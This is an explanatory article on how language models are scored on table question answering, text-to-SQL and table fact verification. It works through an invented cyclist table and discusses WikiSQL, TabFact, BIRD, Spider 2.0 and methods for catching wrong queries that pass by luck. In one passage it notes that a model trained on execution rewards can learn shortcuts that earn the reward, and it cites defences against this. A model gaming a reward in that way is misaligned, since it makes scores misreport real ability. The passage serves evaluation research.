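# How reliably language models answer questions about tables and databases

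## What is a model asked to do with a table, and how is its answer marked?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models to get facts from spreadsheets pasted into a chat window, tables in reports, and databases with millions of rows. Research on how well this works covers three main tasks. In table question answering, the model returns a value from the table or computes an answer from several values. In table fact verification, it decides whether a table supports or refutes a statement. In text-to-SQL, it translates a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database software runs the query to get the answer.

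Most of the errors that researchers describe are simple. A model takes a value from the wrong cell, fails to locate a value, miscounts rows, or writes a query that runs without an error message but answers a different question. Error rates depend partly on how many times researchers run the model, how strictly they compare its answer with the stored one, and whether the stored answer is right. They also depend on the model, and most of the detailed error studies use small or mid-sized models.

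### A table of six rows

This invented table is small enough to check by eye. Each row gives a cyclist's country and team, a season, and the number of races the cyclist won that season.

| Rider | Country | Team | Year | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau | France | Alto | 2019 | 4 |
| Rossi | Italy | Borea | 2019 | 7 |
| Peeters | Belgium | Alto | 2020 | 3 |
| Garnier | France | Corvo | 2021 | 5 |
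| Bianchi | Italy | Alto | 2021 | 2 |
| Lambert | France | Borea | 2022 | 6 |

A model that works on text receives a sequence of tokens, so somebody first has to write the grid out as one line. Researchers call this step serialization, or linearization. The usual method, as Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Improving Table Understanding with LLMs and Entity-Oriented Search*, is to join a description of the task to the serialized table and feed the whole string to the model. In Markdown, a light markup for plain text, the string begins like this:

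```
| Rider | Country | Team | Year | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau | France | Alto | 2019 | 4 |
| Rossi | Italy | Borea | 2019 | 7 |
```

In JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the same two rows look like this:

```
[{"Rider": "Moreau", "Country": "France", "Team": "Alto",
  "Year": 2019, "Wins": 4},
 {"Rider": "Rossi", "Country": "Italy", "Team": "Borea",
  "Year": 2019, "Wins": 7}]
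```

The line breaks are for human readers, since the model receives each one as at most another token. Markdown gives each column name once, at the top. This kind of JSON repeats the name beside every value, which makes the text longer but makes clear that the 7 is a number of wins. A survey, *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), describes Markdown as the most common choice because it is readable and uses few tokens, with JSON, HTML and LaTeX among the alternatives. Studies use different formats, which matters when comparing them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, mainly gave their models JSON but also tried CSV (values separated by commas) and Markdown. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, prepared every table in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX to vary the format while keeping the content the same.

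Serialization changes which cells are next to each other. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the row-by-row order formally. A table of n rows and m columns becomes a sequence of m(n + 1) entries, made up of the m headers and then the cells of each row in turn, so the cell in row i and column j is entry im + j. The cyclist table has m = 5 and n = 6, so it makes 35 entries. The header "Wins" is entry 5, and the numbers under it are entries 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35. Lambert's 6 comes thirty entries after its header, and a model that adds up the column has to pick out every fifth entry.

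Cells in real tables usually take more than one token, and the average is 5.2 in the tables that Xie and colleagues collected. At that average, a cell and the one directly below it are about 26 tokens apart in a five-column table and about 260 apart in a fifty-column table.

One can also write the table column by column, for instance as JSON that lists the values under each column name, a variant that *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) includes in its catalogue of formats. This puts all six win totals together but separates Garnier's name from Garnier's total of 5. To find that total in plain row-by-row text, a model has to work out that "Wins" is the fifth header and take the fifth value in Garnier's row. In column-by-column text, it has to work out that Garnier is the fourth rider and take the fourth value under "Wins". *Table Serialization Determines Which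 Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two orders on identical tables.

### Four tasks by hand

The question "Which team did Garnier ride for?" is a lookup. It names a row (Garnier) and a column (Team), and the answer is the value in the cell where they meet, "Corvo". Ma and colleagues test this operation with prompts that end in an instruction to return only the value. A model can err by reading the wrong row of the right column, which gives "Alto", or the wrong column of the right row, which gives "France".

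A reverse lookup starts from a value and asks for the row, column or position it belongs to. To answer "Which rider has 7 wins?", the model must find 7 in the Wins column and read across to Rossi. The question may also ask for coordinates, such as row 4, column 3 for "Corvo", not counting the header. Values can repeat, though row names usually don't, so a reverse lookup can have more than one right answer. "Who rode in 2021?" has two, Garnier and Bianchi.

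Benchmarks name these tasks differently, and some swap the meanings of "lookup" and "reverse lookup". In *NeedleInATable* (2025), a benchmark of long tables, "cell locating" means returning a cell's content given its row and column numbers, while "cell lookup" means answering an ordinary question whose answer is a single cell.

Counting requires checking every row of the table. To answer "How many riders are from France?", one reads down the Country column and finds three matches, in rows 1, 4 and 6. A counting error is a wrong number of rows or items, usually because the model skipped a row, counted one twice, or applied the condition wrongly. For example, overlooking Lambert at the bottom of the table gives a count of two.

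The last task is to check the statement "Of the six riders, three are French and three are Italian." It makes three claims, and all must be true. There are six riders and three are French, but only Rossi and Bianchi are Italian, so the table refutes the statement. In *TabFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) say this differs from ordinary question answering because one sentence can combine several questions, and the model gives a single verdict on all of them.

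Yang and colleagues use the term "data referencing error" for a mistake in reading the table, which can occur in any of these tasks. The error is either an incorrect citation, where the model gives a value that does not match the table, or an omission, where it leaves out a value or row that the task requires. "Garnier rode for Alto" is an incorrect citation. A list of French riders without Lambert is an omission, and if the model then counts the riders on its list, the count will be wrong too. The term covers errors in the model's written working as well as in its final answer.

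### The same count in SQL

With a database, the model need not do the counting. It can write this instead:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM riders
WHERE Country = 'France';
```

FROM names the table. WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition, here those of Moreau, Garnier and Lambert. SELECT specifies what to return from those rows, and COUNT counts them, so the database returns 3. If the first line were `SELECT Rider`, the database would return the three names.

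In SQL, the lookup becomes `SELECT Team FROM riders WHERE Rider = 'Garnier'`, and the reverse lookup becomes `SELECT Rider FROM riders WHERE Wins = 7`. For a database, these are the same operation on different columns. Checking the statement about the riders would take three counts, each compared with the number claimed.

Database software runs a query reliably over every row, so errors come from the query itself. A query containing `WHERE Country = 'French'` is valid SQL but returns 0, because no cell contains that word. The model may have no way of knowing this, since many text-to-SQL tests give it the question and the schema (the names of the tables and columns) but not the stored values. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, therefore attach hints to many questions, such as a note that a basketball database records the position "center" as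 the letter C.

### From output to score

At each step of its answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose that, for the count of French riders, the model at temperature 1 gives "3" a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token, here "3". Doing this at every step is called greedy decoding, or deterministic decoding in some papers.

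Greedy decoding is common in this field. Ma and colleagues used it on two Qwen models with 3 billion parameters and on Phi-3.5 Mini. Ahsan and colleagues used it on a much wider range of models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both of which now have successors. Nguyen and colleagues used different settings within one system, with the temperature at zero for final answers and at 0.4 for writing queries.

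Unlike greedy decoding, self-consistency relies on randomness. The researcher samples several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero and keeps the most common one. If five samples give 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the answer is 3. Nguyen and colleagues cite some systems that draw 50 samples per question and others that draw more than 100.

Researchers mark a model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which is the answer or query that the makers of a benchmark stored as correct. It is also called the "gold" answer or "ground truth". For the question about seven wins, it is "Rossi". People usually write these references, sometimes with elaborate checks. For the database questions of Li, Hui and colleagues, two annotators wrote SQL independently, and experts intervened when the two queries returned different results.

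Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer, usually after light clean-up. Ahsan and colleagues, for example, normalize spaces and capitals and strip openings such as "the answer is". If the reference is "Rossi", then "rossi" is right, but "Rossi, who rode for Borea" is wrong even though it names the right rider. Ahsan and colleagues compare lists as sets, so order doesn't matter, but a list with one name missing scores nothing.

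The corresponding measure for SQL is execution accuracy, the share of all questions for which the model's query and the reference query return the same result on the same database. `SELECT COUNT(Rider)` and `SELECT COUNT(*)` differ as text, but both return 3 for the French riders, so both count as right. A query that instead counts the riders `WHERE Team = 'Alto'` also counts as right, because three riders happen to belong to that team. Pasupat and Liang (2015) noted in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* that when the right answer is a small number, counting rows with some unrelated property can easily produce it.

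### The main benchmarks

Pasupat and Liang (2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions, a set of 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables. They sorted 200 of the questions by hand and found that only 13.5% could be answered with a lookup alone. Many of the rest required counting, finding a maximum or doing arithmetic. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, which pairs 80,654 questions with SQL queries, each on a single table. TabFact, from Chen and colleagues, has about 118,000 statements on 16,000 tables, which average 14 rows and five or six columns.

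BIRD, by Li, Hui and colleagues, moved to real databases. It has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, which average 549,000 rows. *Spider 2.0*, by Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024), followed with 632 tasks from company-style databases that average more than 700 columns. Its reference queries average 148 tokens, compared with 12 in WikiSQL. In the full version, the model works as an agent, so it runs a query or script, reads the output and revises. The Lite and Snow versions, with 547 tasks each, require only a SQL query.

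At this scale, one question can have several defensible answers. If the question is which French rider has the most wins, one query may return the name, "Lambert", and another the name and the number of wins, "Lambert, 6". Lei and colleagues wrote scoring scripts that ignore columns the question does not require. But *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that the maintainers found many tasks, released with a single reference query, that can be answered by other valid queries with different correct results, and that they have kept updating the evaluation.

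Some table tasks have no single correct output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) cover 26 kinds of task in *TReB*. They score table summaries by similarity to a reference text and use a second language model to judge multi-step analyses. The five benchmarks below use only answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Task | What the model receives | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Table question answering | A table and a question | The value or list of values equals the reference answer |
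| WikiSQL | Text-to-SQL on one table | A question and the column names | The query returns the reference result; a separate score requires the same query text |
| TabFact | Table fact verification | A table and a statement | The label, "entailed" or "refuted", equals the reference label |
| BIRD | Text-to-SQL on large databases | A question, a database and hints about its contents | The query returns the reference result; a separate score also rewards speed |
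| Spider 2.0 | Text-to-SQL and data work on company-style databases | A question and documentation, with either a schema or a live database and code files | The result matches the reference on the columns the question calls for |

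## What does WikiSQL test, and when does it count a query as correct?

WikiSQL is the oldest and simplest of the text-to-SQL benchmarks in the table above. The best systems' scores rose from 36% to 90% in under two years, and by then a large share of the remaining failures came from problems in the benchmark's own questions and reference queries.

### Questions written backwards from queries

Zhong and colleagues produced the queries first and the questions afterwards. They took tables that other researchers had extracted from Wikipedia and dropped small or untidy ones, such as those with fewer than five rows or five columns, an empty column name, or a cell longer than 50 characters. They also cut the last row of each table, because on Wikipedia it often holds totals. The cyclist table, with five columns and six rows, would only just have qualified.

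A program then generated six random queries per table. It picked a column to return, sometimes with an aggregate (a function such as COUNT or MAX that reduces many values to one), and added conditions using values from the table. The program kept a query only if it returned something, and it removed any condition that made no difference to the result. For the cyclist table, it might have produced this:

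```
SELECT COUNT(Rider)
FROM riders
WHERE Team = 'Alto' AND Year > 2020;
```

A template turned each query into a stilted question, such as "What is the count of Rider where Team is Alto and Year is greater than 2020?" A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw that question with the first four rows of the table and reworded it, perhaps as "How many Alto riders raced after 2020?" Two other workers checked whether the new wording meant the same thing. Zhong and colleagues kept it if at least one of them approved it and it differed from the template's version by more than ten characters.

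Of the 80,654 questions that came out of this, 56,355 are for training, 8,421 for development and 15,878 for testing. Each table appears in only one of the three parts, so a system has never seen the tables in its test. (*Semantic Parsing with Syntax- and Table-Aware SQL Generation* (2018) gives a total of 87,726 questions, probably from an earlier release.)

Working backwards made it cheap to collect questions on this scale, but it also meant that a question and its reference query could have different answers. The program chose aggregates regardless of what a column meant, so it could easily produce `SELECT COUNT(Wins) FROM riders WHERE Rider = 'Garnier'`. A worker asked to reword "the count of Wins where Rider is Garnier" will naturally write "How many wins did Garnier have?" The answer is 5, but the reference query counts matching rows and returns 1.

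Every query in WikiSQL has the same form: one column, at most one aggregate, and a list of conditions joined by AND. A condition compares a column with a value using =, > or <. The form is so regular that the original files don't contain SQL text. They hold numbers for the column, the aggregate and each condition, so the query about Alto riders would look like this:

```
{"sel": 0, "agg": 3, "conds": [[2, 0, "Alto"], [3, 1, 2020]]}
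```

WikiSQL leaves out much of ordinary SQL. A WikiSQL query can return the highest number of wins in the cyclist table but not the name of the rider who had them, because that takes sorting or a query inside a query. It also can't find the country with the most riders, which takes grouping, list the riders from France or Belgium, which takes OR, or join two tables. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) defend simple benchmarks by citing an analysis of 8.1 million queries at Uber, in which fewer than 1% used operators such as UNION. But over 62% of the 8.1 million used a join, so most of them couldn't be written as WikiSQL queries.

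### Two ways to be right

Besides execution accuracy, Zhong and colleagues used a stricter score, logical-form accuracy, which is the share of generated queries that are identical to the reference query. They reported both because each has a known flaw, and the question about Alto riders shows both flaws.

```
-- Reference query: returns 1 (Bianchi)
SELECT COUNT(Rider) FROM riders
WHERE Team = 'Alto' AND Year > 2020;

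-- Correct, but not identical: returns 1 (Bianchi)
SELECT COUNT(Country) FROM riders
WHERE Year > 2020 AND Team = 'Alto';

-- Wrong, but the result matches: returns 1 (Moreau)
SELECT COUNT(Rider) FROM riders
WHERE Team = 'Alto' AND Year < 2020;
```

The query that counts countries is right, because it counts the same rows and every rider in the table has a country. It fails on logical form both because its conditions are in the other order and because it has a different column inside COUNT. The query with the reversed sign is wrong, because it answers the opposite question, about riders before 2020. It passes on execution because Alto happens to have one rider on each side of that year.

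In WikiSQL, a query that differs from the reference can easily return the same result by chance, because many questions pick out a single row and any COUNT query that matches exactly one row returns 1. Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization*, give the example of a question asking how many capital cities Australia has. The table lists countries and capitals by both their English and local names. The reference query uses the local-name columns and the query from the paper's model uses the English ones, but both return 1.

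### From 36% to 90%

Zhong and colleagues published the first results with the dataset. A general-purpose translation network, which could output any word in its vocabulary, reached 35.9% execution accuracy. Restricting the output to words from the question, the column names and a short list of SQL terms raised the score to 53.3%. Predicting the aggregate, the column and the conditions separately raised it to 57.1%. Their final system, Seq2SQL, also learned by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for a query that returned the right result, −1 for a wrong result and −2 for invalid SQL. It reached 59.4%.

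Hwang and colleagues collected the test scores of the systems that followed and added their own, SQLova.

| System | Year | Logical-form accuracy | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation network | 2017 | 23.4% | 35.9% |
| Seq2SQL | 2017 | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SQLNet | 2017 | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| TypeSQL | 2018 | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| Coarse2Fine | 2018 | 71.7% | 78.5% |
| IncSQL | 2018 | 49.9% | 83.7% |
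| SQLova | 2019 | 80.7% | 86.2% |
| SQLova, testing its guesses on the table | 2019 | 83.6% | 89.6% |

IncSQL shows how much the choice of score can matter. It is well ahead of Coarse2Fine on execution accuracy but barely better than Seq2SQL on logical form accuracy. Hwang and colleagues also scored their own models' logical form slightly more leniently, ignoring the order of conditions.

SQLova uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to read the question and the column names together. Six small classifiers then fill in the fixed form's column, aggregate and number of conditions, and each condition's column, operator and value. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the classifiers with a component that wrote the query token by token, logical-form accuracy dropped to 56.4%. Much of the progress on WikiSQL therefore came from building its fixed form into the system, and that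 gain would not carry over to a benchmark with freer queries.

The result in the last row of the table was obtained with execution-guided decoding, in which SQLova runs partial queries while generating them and discards candidates that fail or return nothing. This suits WikiSQL very well, because its makers kept only queries that return a result. It also lets the system check its guesses against cell values that the original task withholds.

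*Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA* (2020) described the leading WikiSQL systems as superhuman, with over 80% of queries and about 90% of answers correct.

### What was wrong with the last 10%

The word "superhuman" comes from an experiment by Hwang and colleagues. They gave 1,551 randomly chosen test questions to 246 crowd workers, who looked at the table and typed or pasted the answer. The workers got 88.3% right. On the same questions, SQLova scored 86.8%, or 91.0% with execution guidance.

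The workers' score understates how well people can do this task. They were not experts, they had to reproduce the spelling and spacing of cells exactly, and some applied only one of two conditions joined by "and". The researchers corrected the reference answers by hand before scoring the workers. Still, the comparison shows that a careful reader would score well below 100%.

On the development set, 1,533 of SQLova's queries differed from the reference. Hwang and colleagues took 100 of these at random and judged each one by hand.

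| Finding | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No correct query was possible from the question and column names | 26 |
| Reference query wrong, SQLova's query right | 41 |
| Reference query wrong, SQLova's query also wrong | 8 |
| Reference query right, SQLova's query wrong | 25 |

In most of the 26 impossible cases, the column names lacked information that the question needed. Three had several valid queries, one needed a query inside a query, and one was ambiguous because "the number of the player" could mean a shirt number or a count of players. Of the 49 wrong reference queries, 45 had the wrong aggregate. For the question "How many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode 'Buzzkill'?", the reference query counts rows and returns 1. SQLova returned 13.13, the viewing figure in the table, and was marked wrong. This is the problem introduced at the wording stage, when "count of" became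 "how many".

If the sample is typical, about 7.5 of the 18 points that SQLova lost on logical form came from correct queries marked wrong. The sample is small, and the judges had built the system themselves, but mistakes such as giving one row as a viewing figure are easy to recognize. The same numbers imply that at least 9% of the reference queries in the development set are wrong, since 49% of 1,533 is about 750 out of 8,421. A model that always wrote the right query would therefore lose several points, and two systems that both score around 90% may differ only in how often they repeat the benchmark's mistakes. Hwang and colleagues concluded that a score near 90% could be close to the upper limit.

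### WikiSQL since 2025

Pihulski and colleagues describe WikiSQL as largely abandoned, and built LLMSQL to revive it. They replaced the numeric codes with ordinary SQL, removed duplicates, filled in about 140 missing column names and repaired numbers stored as text. When they ran the reference queries as ordinary SQL, 49% returned nothing, mostly because of mismatched capitalization (a search for "butler" does not find "Butler"). After they fixed the capitalization, about 8% still returned nothing, or 10% including COUNT queries that returned zero. They did not correct queries that used the wrong aggregate, because choosing between COUNT and SUM requires someone to understand the question.

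They then tested general-purpose models without training them on the task. These are their scores on the full cleaned dataset, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion parameters) | 22.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 53.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini (3.8 billion) | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4.3 billion) | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.5% |
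| OpenAI o4-mini | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.6% |

If a model's output contained several queries, the scoring program ran up to ten of them and accepted the answer if any one matched. Even with this generous scoring, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both strong reasoning models in 2025, scored a little below what SQLova had reached in 2019 on the original test set. SQLova had trained on tens of thousands of WikiSQL questions and so had learned how WikiSQL's reference queries tend to look, so its higher score doesn't show that it writes better SQL.

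The small models' results suggest the same thing. After training on LLMSQL's own examples, four of them scored above 90%, including the Llama model that had scored 22%. Some of this is clearly useful learning, such as keeping to the allowed functions. Models without this training often wrote needlessly complicated queries, with subqueries that the benchmark never uses. But a model can also pick up the habit of writing COUNT wherever the reference queries do, and that would raise its score too.

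The other current use of WikiSQL is as a low-compute test for small models. In *SQuaD-SQL*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write about 50,000 questions with queries in the WikiSQL format, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with a single consumer graphics card. The Qwen model's score rose from 35.6% to 86.9%, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4o. The paper calls the 86.9% execution accuracy in one place and logical-form accuracy in another, so it is hard to compare with earlier results. GPT-4o's score is also surprisingly high for a benchmark with this many wrong references. Neither of these papers tested a frontier model from 2026, and testing one on WikiSQL as it stands would reveal little.

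### Running both queries on many databases

A lucky match depends on the data. The query with the reversed sign passes because of how many Alto riders the table has on either side of 2020, and one new row would expose the error. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) based a general method on this in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. No program can decide in general whether two queries give the same result on every possible database, so the method runs both on a set of databases chosen to expose differences, called a test suite.

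They first make small changes to the reference query, one at a time. They change a number by one, replace a text value, swap > for <, pick another column, or delete a condition. Nearly all of the resulting "neighbor" queries mean something different from the original. The databases are meant to distinguish these neighbors from the reference. For the Alto question, the table below compares the six original rows with a version that has one more Alto rider, in 2022.

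| Query | Result on six rows | Result on seven rows |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Alto, after 2020 | 1 | 2 |
| Alto, before 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| Alto, in 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| Alto, after 2021 | 0 | 1 |
| Alto, any year | 3 | 4 |
| Any team, after 2020 | 3 | 4 |

On six rows, two of the wrong queries return the same result as the reference. On seven rows, none do.

In the real method, a program fills databases with random values that respect the column types and the links between tables. It also mixes in values from the reference query and close variants of them, because random years would almost never fall near 2020. The program keeps a database only if some neighbor gives a different result from the reference query on it, after matching the reference on every database kept so far. A model's query counts as correct only if it matches the reference on every database in the final suite.

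Zhong, Yu and Klein applied this to Spider, a 2018 benchmark with queries over several tables. From 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, the program kept an average of 42 per question, and these exposed over 99% of the neighbors. The researchers then rescored 21 systems from before the chatbot era. On average, the systems wrote wrong queries that passed on the original database for 6.5% of all questions and 11% of the hardest ones. Nobody has published this figure for current models on Spider, but whether a wrong query passes depends on the data and the queries, and longer queries leave more room for mistakes that go undetected.

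Random data misses some differences between queries. A database can distinguish "more than 5,000 rows" from "more than 4,999" only if it has exactly 5,000 matching rows, which almost never happens by chance. A query with many conditions usually returns nothing on random data, and then almost any other query gives the same result. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) proposes first looking for a database on which the reference query returns something, and then checking whether that database separates the query from its neighbors.

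Zhong, Yu and Klein advise against using test suites for WikiSQL, even though they found only one mistake by the suite when they checked about 200,000 queries from eight systems. WikiSQL queries have such a narrow form that, if the order of conditions is ignored, two different queries can have the same meaning only if they count different columns. Comparing the queries directly does nearly as well, and it also checks which column the model chose.

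### Searching for the database that tells two queries apart

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which two queries give different results, rather than relying on random data to expose the difference. It translates both queries into logical constraints on a tiny database whose cell values are unknown, adds the constraint that the results differ, and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy all the constraints. If one query selects rows with id > 1 and the other selects rows with id > 2, the solver returns a table with a single row whose id is 2. The search starts with one row per table and goes up to five. *SpotIt* then runs both queries on the database it found to confirm that their results differ.

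They applied this to ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD, built on models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and the first-place system dropped to third. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, fell from 42.2% to 36.3% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, although the solver could handle only about half of its passing queries. These drops don't count the models' wrong answers, because a difference shows only that the model's query and the reference query disagree. In a sample of 50 differences from the leading system, the reference query was at fault more often than the model's.

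*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a solver, but starts from the steps that the database software would carry out for a query. Each step has a few behaviors worth testing. A filter should be tested on a row that passes and a row that fails, and a join on a row with a match and a row without one. Other targets are duplicate rows and cells that hold NULL, the SQL marker for a missing value. The solver fills in a database that triggers these behaviors. When two queries return different results on it, the user sees the rows that caused the difference.

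One example concerns schools in Amador County, California. The reference query counts school names with COUNT(School), and the model's query counts school codes with COUNT(CDSCode). Both return the same number as long as every school has a name. ParSEval produces a table of three schools, one without a name. COUNT skips NULL, so the reference query returns 2 and the model's returns 3.

The same test would reject the "correct" query that counted countries in the cyclist table. If Bianchi's country were missing, COUNT(Country) would return 0, while COUNT(Rider) would return 1. Zhong, Yu and Klein treat counting any column as equivalent, which holds only if no cell is empty. ParSEval therefore lets the user set the assumptions, such as which columns must be unique. If these allow databases that could never exist in practice, the test can reject queries that would give the right answer on any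 realistic database.

A lack of duplicates in the test data can also hide errors. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a generated query that left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes repeated rows from a result, but passed because the benchmark's database had no repeated values at the time. The paper also tests asking a language model, without a solver, to come up with a database on which two queries would return different results. This method wrongly rejected about 32% of the correct queries.

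Lucky matches matter more when a model is also trained on execution results, as Seq2SQL was, because the model can learn any shortcut that earns the reward. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) addresses this by testing queries on edited copies of a database, for example one without 30% of the relevant customers. Some edits change the right answer and others don't, and a sound query's result should change exactly when the right answer does. The procedure also checks the reference results, dropping a question if its result is empty or a single zero, or if a separately written program gives a different answer.

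### One name, several scoring rules

Even on a single database, two results can count as the same under one implementation of execution accuracy but not under another. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in the IBM paper *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that published implementations differ in how they treat row order, the set of columns and empty results. Their toolkit offers over a dozen measures, including several versions of execution accuracy, so that researchers can apply the same rules to different systems.

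Row order matters for a request such as "List the French riders, most wins first." The reference query sorts by wins and returns Lambert, Garnier and Moreau. Without the sort, a query may return Moreau, Garnier and Lambert. IBM's basic version of execution accuracy marks this wrong because it compares row order when the query specifies one. The official BIRD comparison, as Klopfenstein and colleagues describe it, checks only whether both results contain the same set of rows, so the unsorted list passes. It also ignores repeated rows, so a query missing only DISTINCT passes on any test database, however many duplicates it contains.

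Some tasks, including some in Spider 2.0, also leave open which columns to return, but a strict comparison accepts only the annotator's choice. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) notes that people exploring business data often accept, or even prefer, a looser standard of equivalence. Hassanzadeh and colleagues provide a version of the comparison that tolerates missing or extra columns, and allow several reference queries for one question. Another option is to copy the reference query's column list into the model's query before running it, so that the comparison tests only which rows the model selected.

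Empty results are the easiest to match by accident. If someone asks for the German riders and the right query returns nothing, a wrong query that looks for "Germany" in the Team column can match it by also returning nothing. IBM's non-empty version leaves such cases out. On LLMSQL, where the reference queries for about 8% of questions still return nothing, that rule could shift the same model's score by several points.

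## What does TabFact test, and how much can a yes-or-no answer hide?

Models get the right answer by luck much more often in table fact verification than in text-to-SQL, where a wrong query only occasionally returns the right result. A statement can only be judged true or false, so a model that ignores the table can expect to score about 50%. TabFact scores therefore overstate how often a model has checked a statement against the table. Overall accuracy can also hide a strong tendency to give one of the two answers.

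### True statements, rewritten to be false

Chen and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write true statements about Wikipedia tables with fewer than 50 rows and 10 columns. For the simple part of the dataset, workers earned $0.45 for five plain statements, each about a single row. For the complex part, they earned $0.75 for five statements that rephrased the table's contents and combined several rows, for instance by counting or finding a maximum. On the cyclist table, "Garnier rode for Corvo in 2021" would be simple and "Alto had more riders than any other team" would be complex.

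Workers then made the false statements by rewriting true ones, so the second example might become "Borea had more riders than any other team". They had to keep the style and length, and they could not just add "not" or "never", because a program might learn to spot false statements from the wording alone. True and false statements both average 13.8 words. In a final check, other workers threw out about 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones as unclear or otherwise faulty. TabFact has no label for "the table doesn't say", because workers too easily confused it with "refuted".

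TabFact contains 50,244 simple and 68,031 complex statements, of which 12,779 form the test set. To measure human performance, Chen and colleagues had five workers judge each of about 2,000 test statements and compared their majority vote with the stored label. The resulting score of 92.1% is therefore the accuracy of a small group's vote, not of a single person.

On another sample, workers agreed with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two labels are equally common, two workers agree on about 87.5% of statements. If workers made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 7% of the time, and a majority of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The majority's actual error rate is 8%, so either most workers misjudged the same statements or some of the stored labels are wrong.

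### A trained reader and a search for programs

Chen and colleagues tried two methods. One, Table-BERT, trains BERT, which SQLova also used, to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the statement and the table written out as text. How the table was written out made a large difference. Joining the cells with separators gave 50.4% accuracy, no better than chance. Turning each row into a rough sentence, like "row one's rider is Moreau; the country is France", gave 65.1%. Writing the same sentences column by column gave 57.0%.

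The Latent Program Algorithm (LPA) instead matches words in the statement to cells, picks likely functions from a list of about 50, and tries combinations to build small programs that each return true or false. A second network ranks the programs, and the top program's output becomes the verdict. The best version's accuracy was 65.3%. Both methods scored about 79% on simple statements and 58% on complex ones.

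Like a SQL query, a program can give the right answer by luck. A program that checks "Three riders are French" by counting the French riders' teams also returns "true". The ranking network learned only from verdicts, so such a program would have counted as a good example in training.

Chen and colleagues checked 100 statements by hand to see how often this happened. LPA matched words to cells correctly in 58% of them, and its search found the right program in 51% of those. It therefore had the right program for only about 30% of the statements, less than half its accuracy of 65%.

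### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the statements and tosses a coin for the rest. It gets half of the guesses right, so:

```
accuracy = k + (1 - k) / 2
k = 2 × accuracy - 1
```

By this formula, a model that scores 82% answers 64% of the questions without guessing. It guesses on the other 36% and gets 18% right and 18% wrong, so the share it guesses is twice its error rate. For LPA, a k of 0.30 gives an accuracy of 0.65, almost exactly what it scored. That match is partly luck, since the sample was small and the ranking network won't always have chosen the right program when there was one.

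The formula assumes that the model's guesses are right half the time. If they are right with probability g instead, the share of statements it judges without guessing is k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g). Cues in the wording might raise g to 0.6, and an accuracy of 82% would then mean that the model judges only 55% of statements without guessing. If misleading statements lower g to 0.4, the same accuracy means that it judges 70% without guessing.

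A model can also give the right answer after misreading the table. If it takes Garnier's wins from Moreau's row, it reads 4 instead of 5, but will still correctly accept "Garnier won more than three races". *Table-Text Alignment* (Ho, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge claims about scientific tables and to pick the cells needed to judge them. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 88 of 100 claims but never picked exactly the cells that the annotators had marked.

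### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* reported 70.5% for GPT-3.5 when asked directly, and 82.7% for GPT-4o mini with a method that breaks the task into steps. Those scores are now out of date, and the newer ones below come from *Table-R1* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies the formula for fair guessing.

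| Model | Source | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-BERT (2019) | Chen and colleagues | 65.1% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* | 70.5% | 41% |
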